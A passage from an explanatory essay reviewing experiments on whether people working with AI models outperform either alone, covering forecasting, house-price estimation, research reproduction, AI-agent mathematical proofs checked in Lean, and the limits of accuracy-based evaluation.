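*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, by Riedl and Weidmann, gives a more favourable result. It compared people, AI models and teams on a set of questions, of which people alone answered 55.5% correctly. People working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they can't just have been copying its answers. Llama-3.1-8B did far worse than GPT-4o when each worked alone, but it helped people nearly as much. Testing models by themselves may therefore be a poor guide to which one helps people most.

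An experiment on research work was less favourable to AI. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams check whether published social science findings could be reproduced. Teams of people with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI but no better than people without AI, so the experiment did not show even augmentation. Epoch AI set office tasks for newer models, and none completed them to the standard expected of staff. It tested the models alone, so the results don't show how much a person would gain from working with one.

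### What the person knows that the machine does not

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a person and an AI make different errors. They may have different information, or they may process the same information differently. The researchers tested each reason in an experiment, and in both experiments the team did better than either the person or the AI alone.

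In the experiment on information, the AI estimated house prices from a table of data, while people also saw a photograph of the house. A person might see that the roof was falling in, which the table did not record. This kind of synergy could disappear with a model that can also interpret the photograph. It should last longer where the extra information is hard to put into a computer, such as what a doctor learns from talking to a patient.

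Forecasting shows the same pattern. Hemmer and colleagues cite work from the 1990s which found that combining a statistical forecast with a prediction from someone who knew the circumstances could improve accuracy. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies where staff adjusted the computer's demand forecasts. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones tended to worsen them. A likely reason is that people made large changes when they knew something specific, such as that a big customer was about to leave, and small ones when they only had a feeling. A company could therefore let staff overrule the forecast only if they can name a fact it doesn't take into account.

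Those forecasts came from statistical programs that could not read the news or customer emails. A language model with access to both would already have some of the information that made the large adjustments useful.

### People who direct AI mathematicians

In most of these experiments, the AI advises and a person decides. Mathematicians who work with AI have largely reversed these roles. The person chooses a problem and suggests directions, AI agents do most of the work, and a proof checker such as Lean checks whether the result is right.

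In December 2026, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano published a proof of part of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The 1984 conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can split into primes in more than one way. Each system has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. The proof shows that one part of the class group, the 5-torsion, has an average size of exactly 2 across a large family of these systems. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), mathematicians proved the corresponding statement for 3 in 1971 and then made no further step for 55 years.

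Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, was the only human collaborator. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the arguments came from Cogentic, a system of AI agents that runs on Gemini 4. Cogentic also wrote the formal proof, so Pagano probably contributed some mixture of choosing the problem, suggesting approaches and judging which partial results were worth pursuing. Any of these could have been decisive, or the agents might have succeeded without them.

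People contributed in a different way to the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September 2026. One researcher directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote it in 11 days. The job was very large, but it consisted of translating a published human proof into a form a computer could check. Andrew Wiles and other mathematicians, who were not part of the team, had found the ideas in the 1990s.

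There seems to be no published trial in which the same agents attempted either task without their human partner. The closest evidence is six papers from a week before the Cohen–Lenstra result. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cogentic produced them with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt. One gives a method for splitting whole numbers into primes, and its proven speed beats the previous record from 1992. Cogentic can evidently do original research without a mathematician guiding it. But these were different problems, and people still chose them, so the papers don't show whether it would have proved the Cohen–Lenstra result without Pagano.

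Mathematics would be a good subject for a proper test, because researchers can use Lean to check whether proofs are correct. They could take a hundred open problems, randomly assign half to agents alone and half to agents working with a mathematician, and give both groups the same amount of computing. Repeating the Cohen–Lenstra proof with a later model and without Pagano would not be enough, because the model might have been trained on the answer.

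The guidance arrangement in the inventory game comes closest to such a test, and the person's guidance did not help. Expert mathematicians may have much more to offer than players of a stock-ordering game, and the way Levent Alpöge steered Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that they sometimes do.

### What the experiments leave out

Most of the experiments judge a team by a single score, usually accuracy, which counts all errors equally. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 aircraft repair reports and makes 50 errors, 5 of them dangerous. A team of the AI and an engineer makes 60 errors, only 1 of them dangerous. The team is less accurate (94% against 95%). But if a dangerous error costs $1 million and any other error $1,000, the AI's errors cost about $5 million and the team's about $1.1 million. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that take such costs into account.

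The person's time also costs money. If the engineer spends six minutes on each report, 1,000 reports take 100 hours, while the AI might finish them in a few minutes. Where errors do little damage, a team could be slightly more accurate than the AI and still be a waste of money. Where the law requires a person to make the decision, the AI alone isn't an option, so augmentation is the result that matters.

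Experiments that last less than an hour also can't measure how a team changes over time. After a year with the same system, a radiologist might know which kinds of image it misreads. She might also have lost some of her own skill through lack of practice, and so notice fewer of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis does not cover such effects.

People hired online for small tasks gained less from generative AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate how much professionals could gain.

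The 2024 analysis also leaves out work that neither partner can do alone, because it includes only experiments that scored the person and the AI separately. For example, an investigator and a language model might together uncover a fraud that neither could have proved alone, because the model can read ten million company emails and the investigator can visit a warehouse to see whether the goods on the invoices exist.
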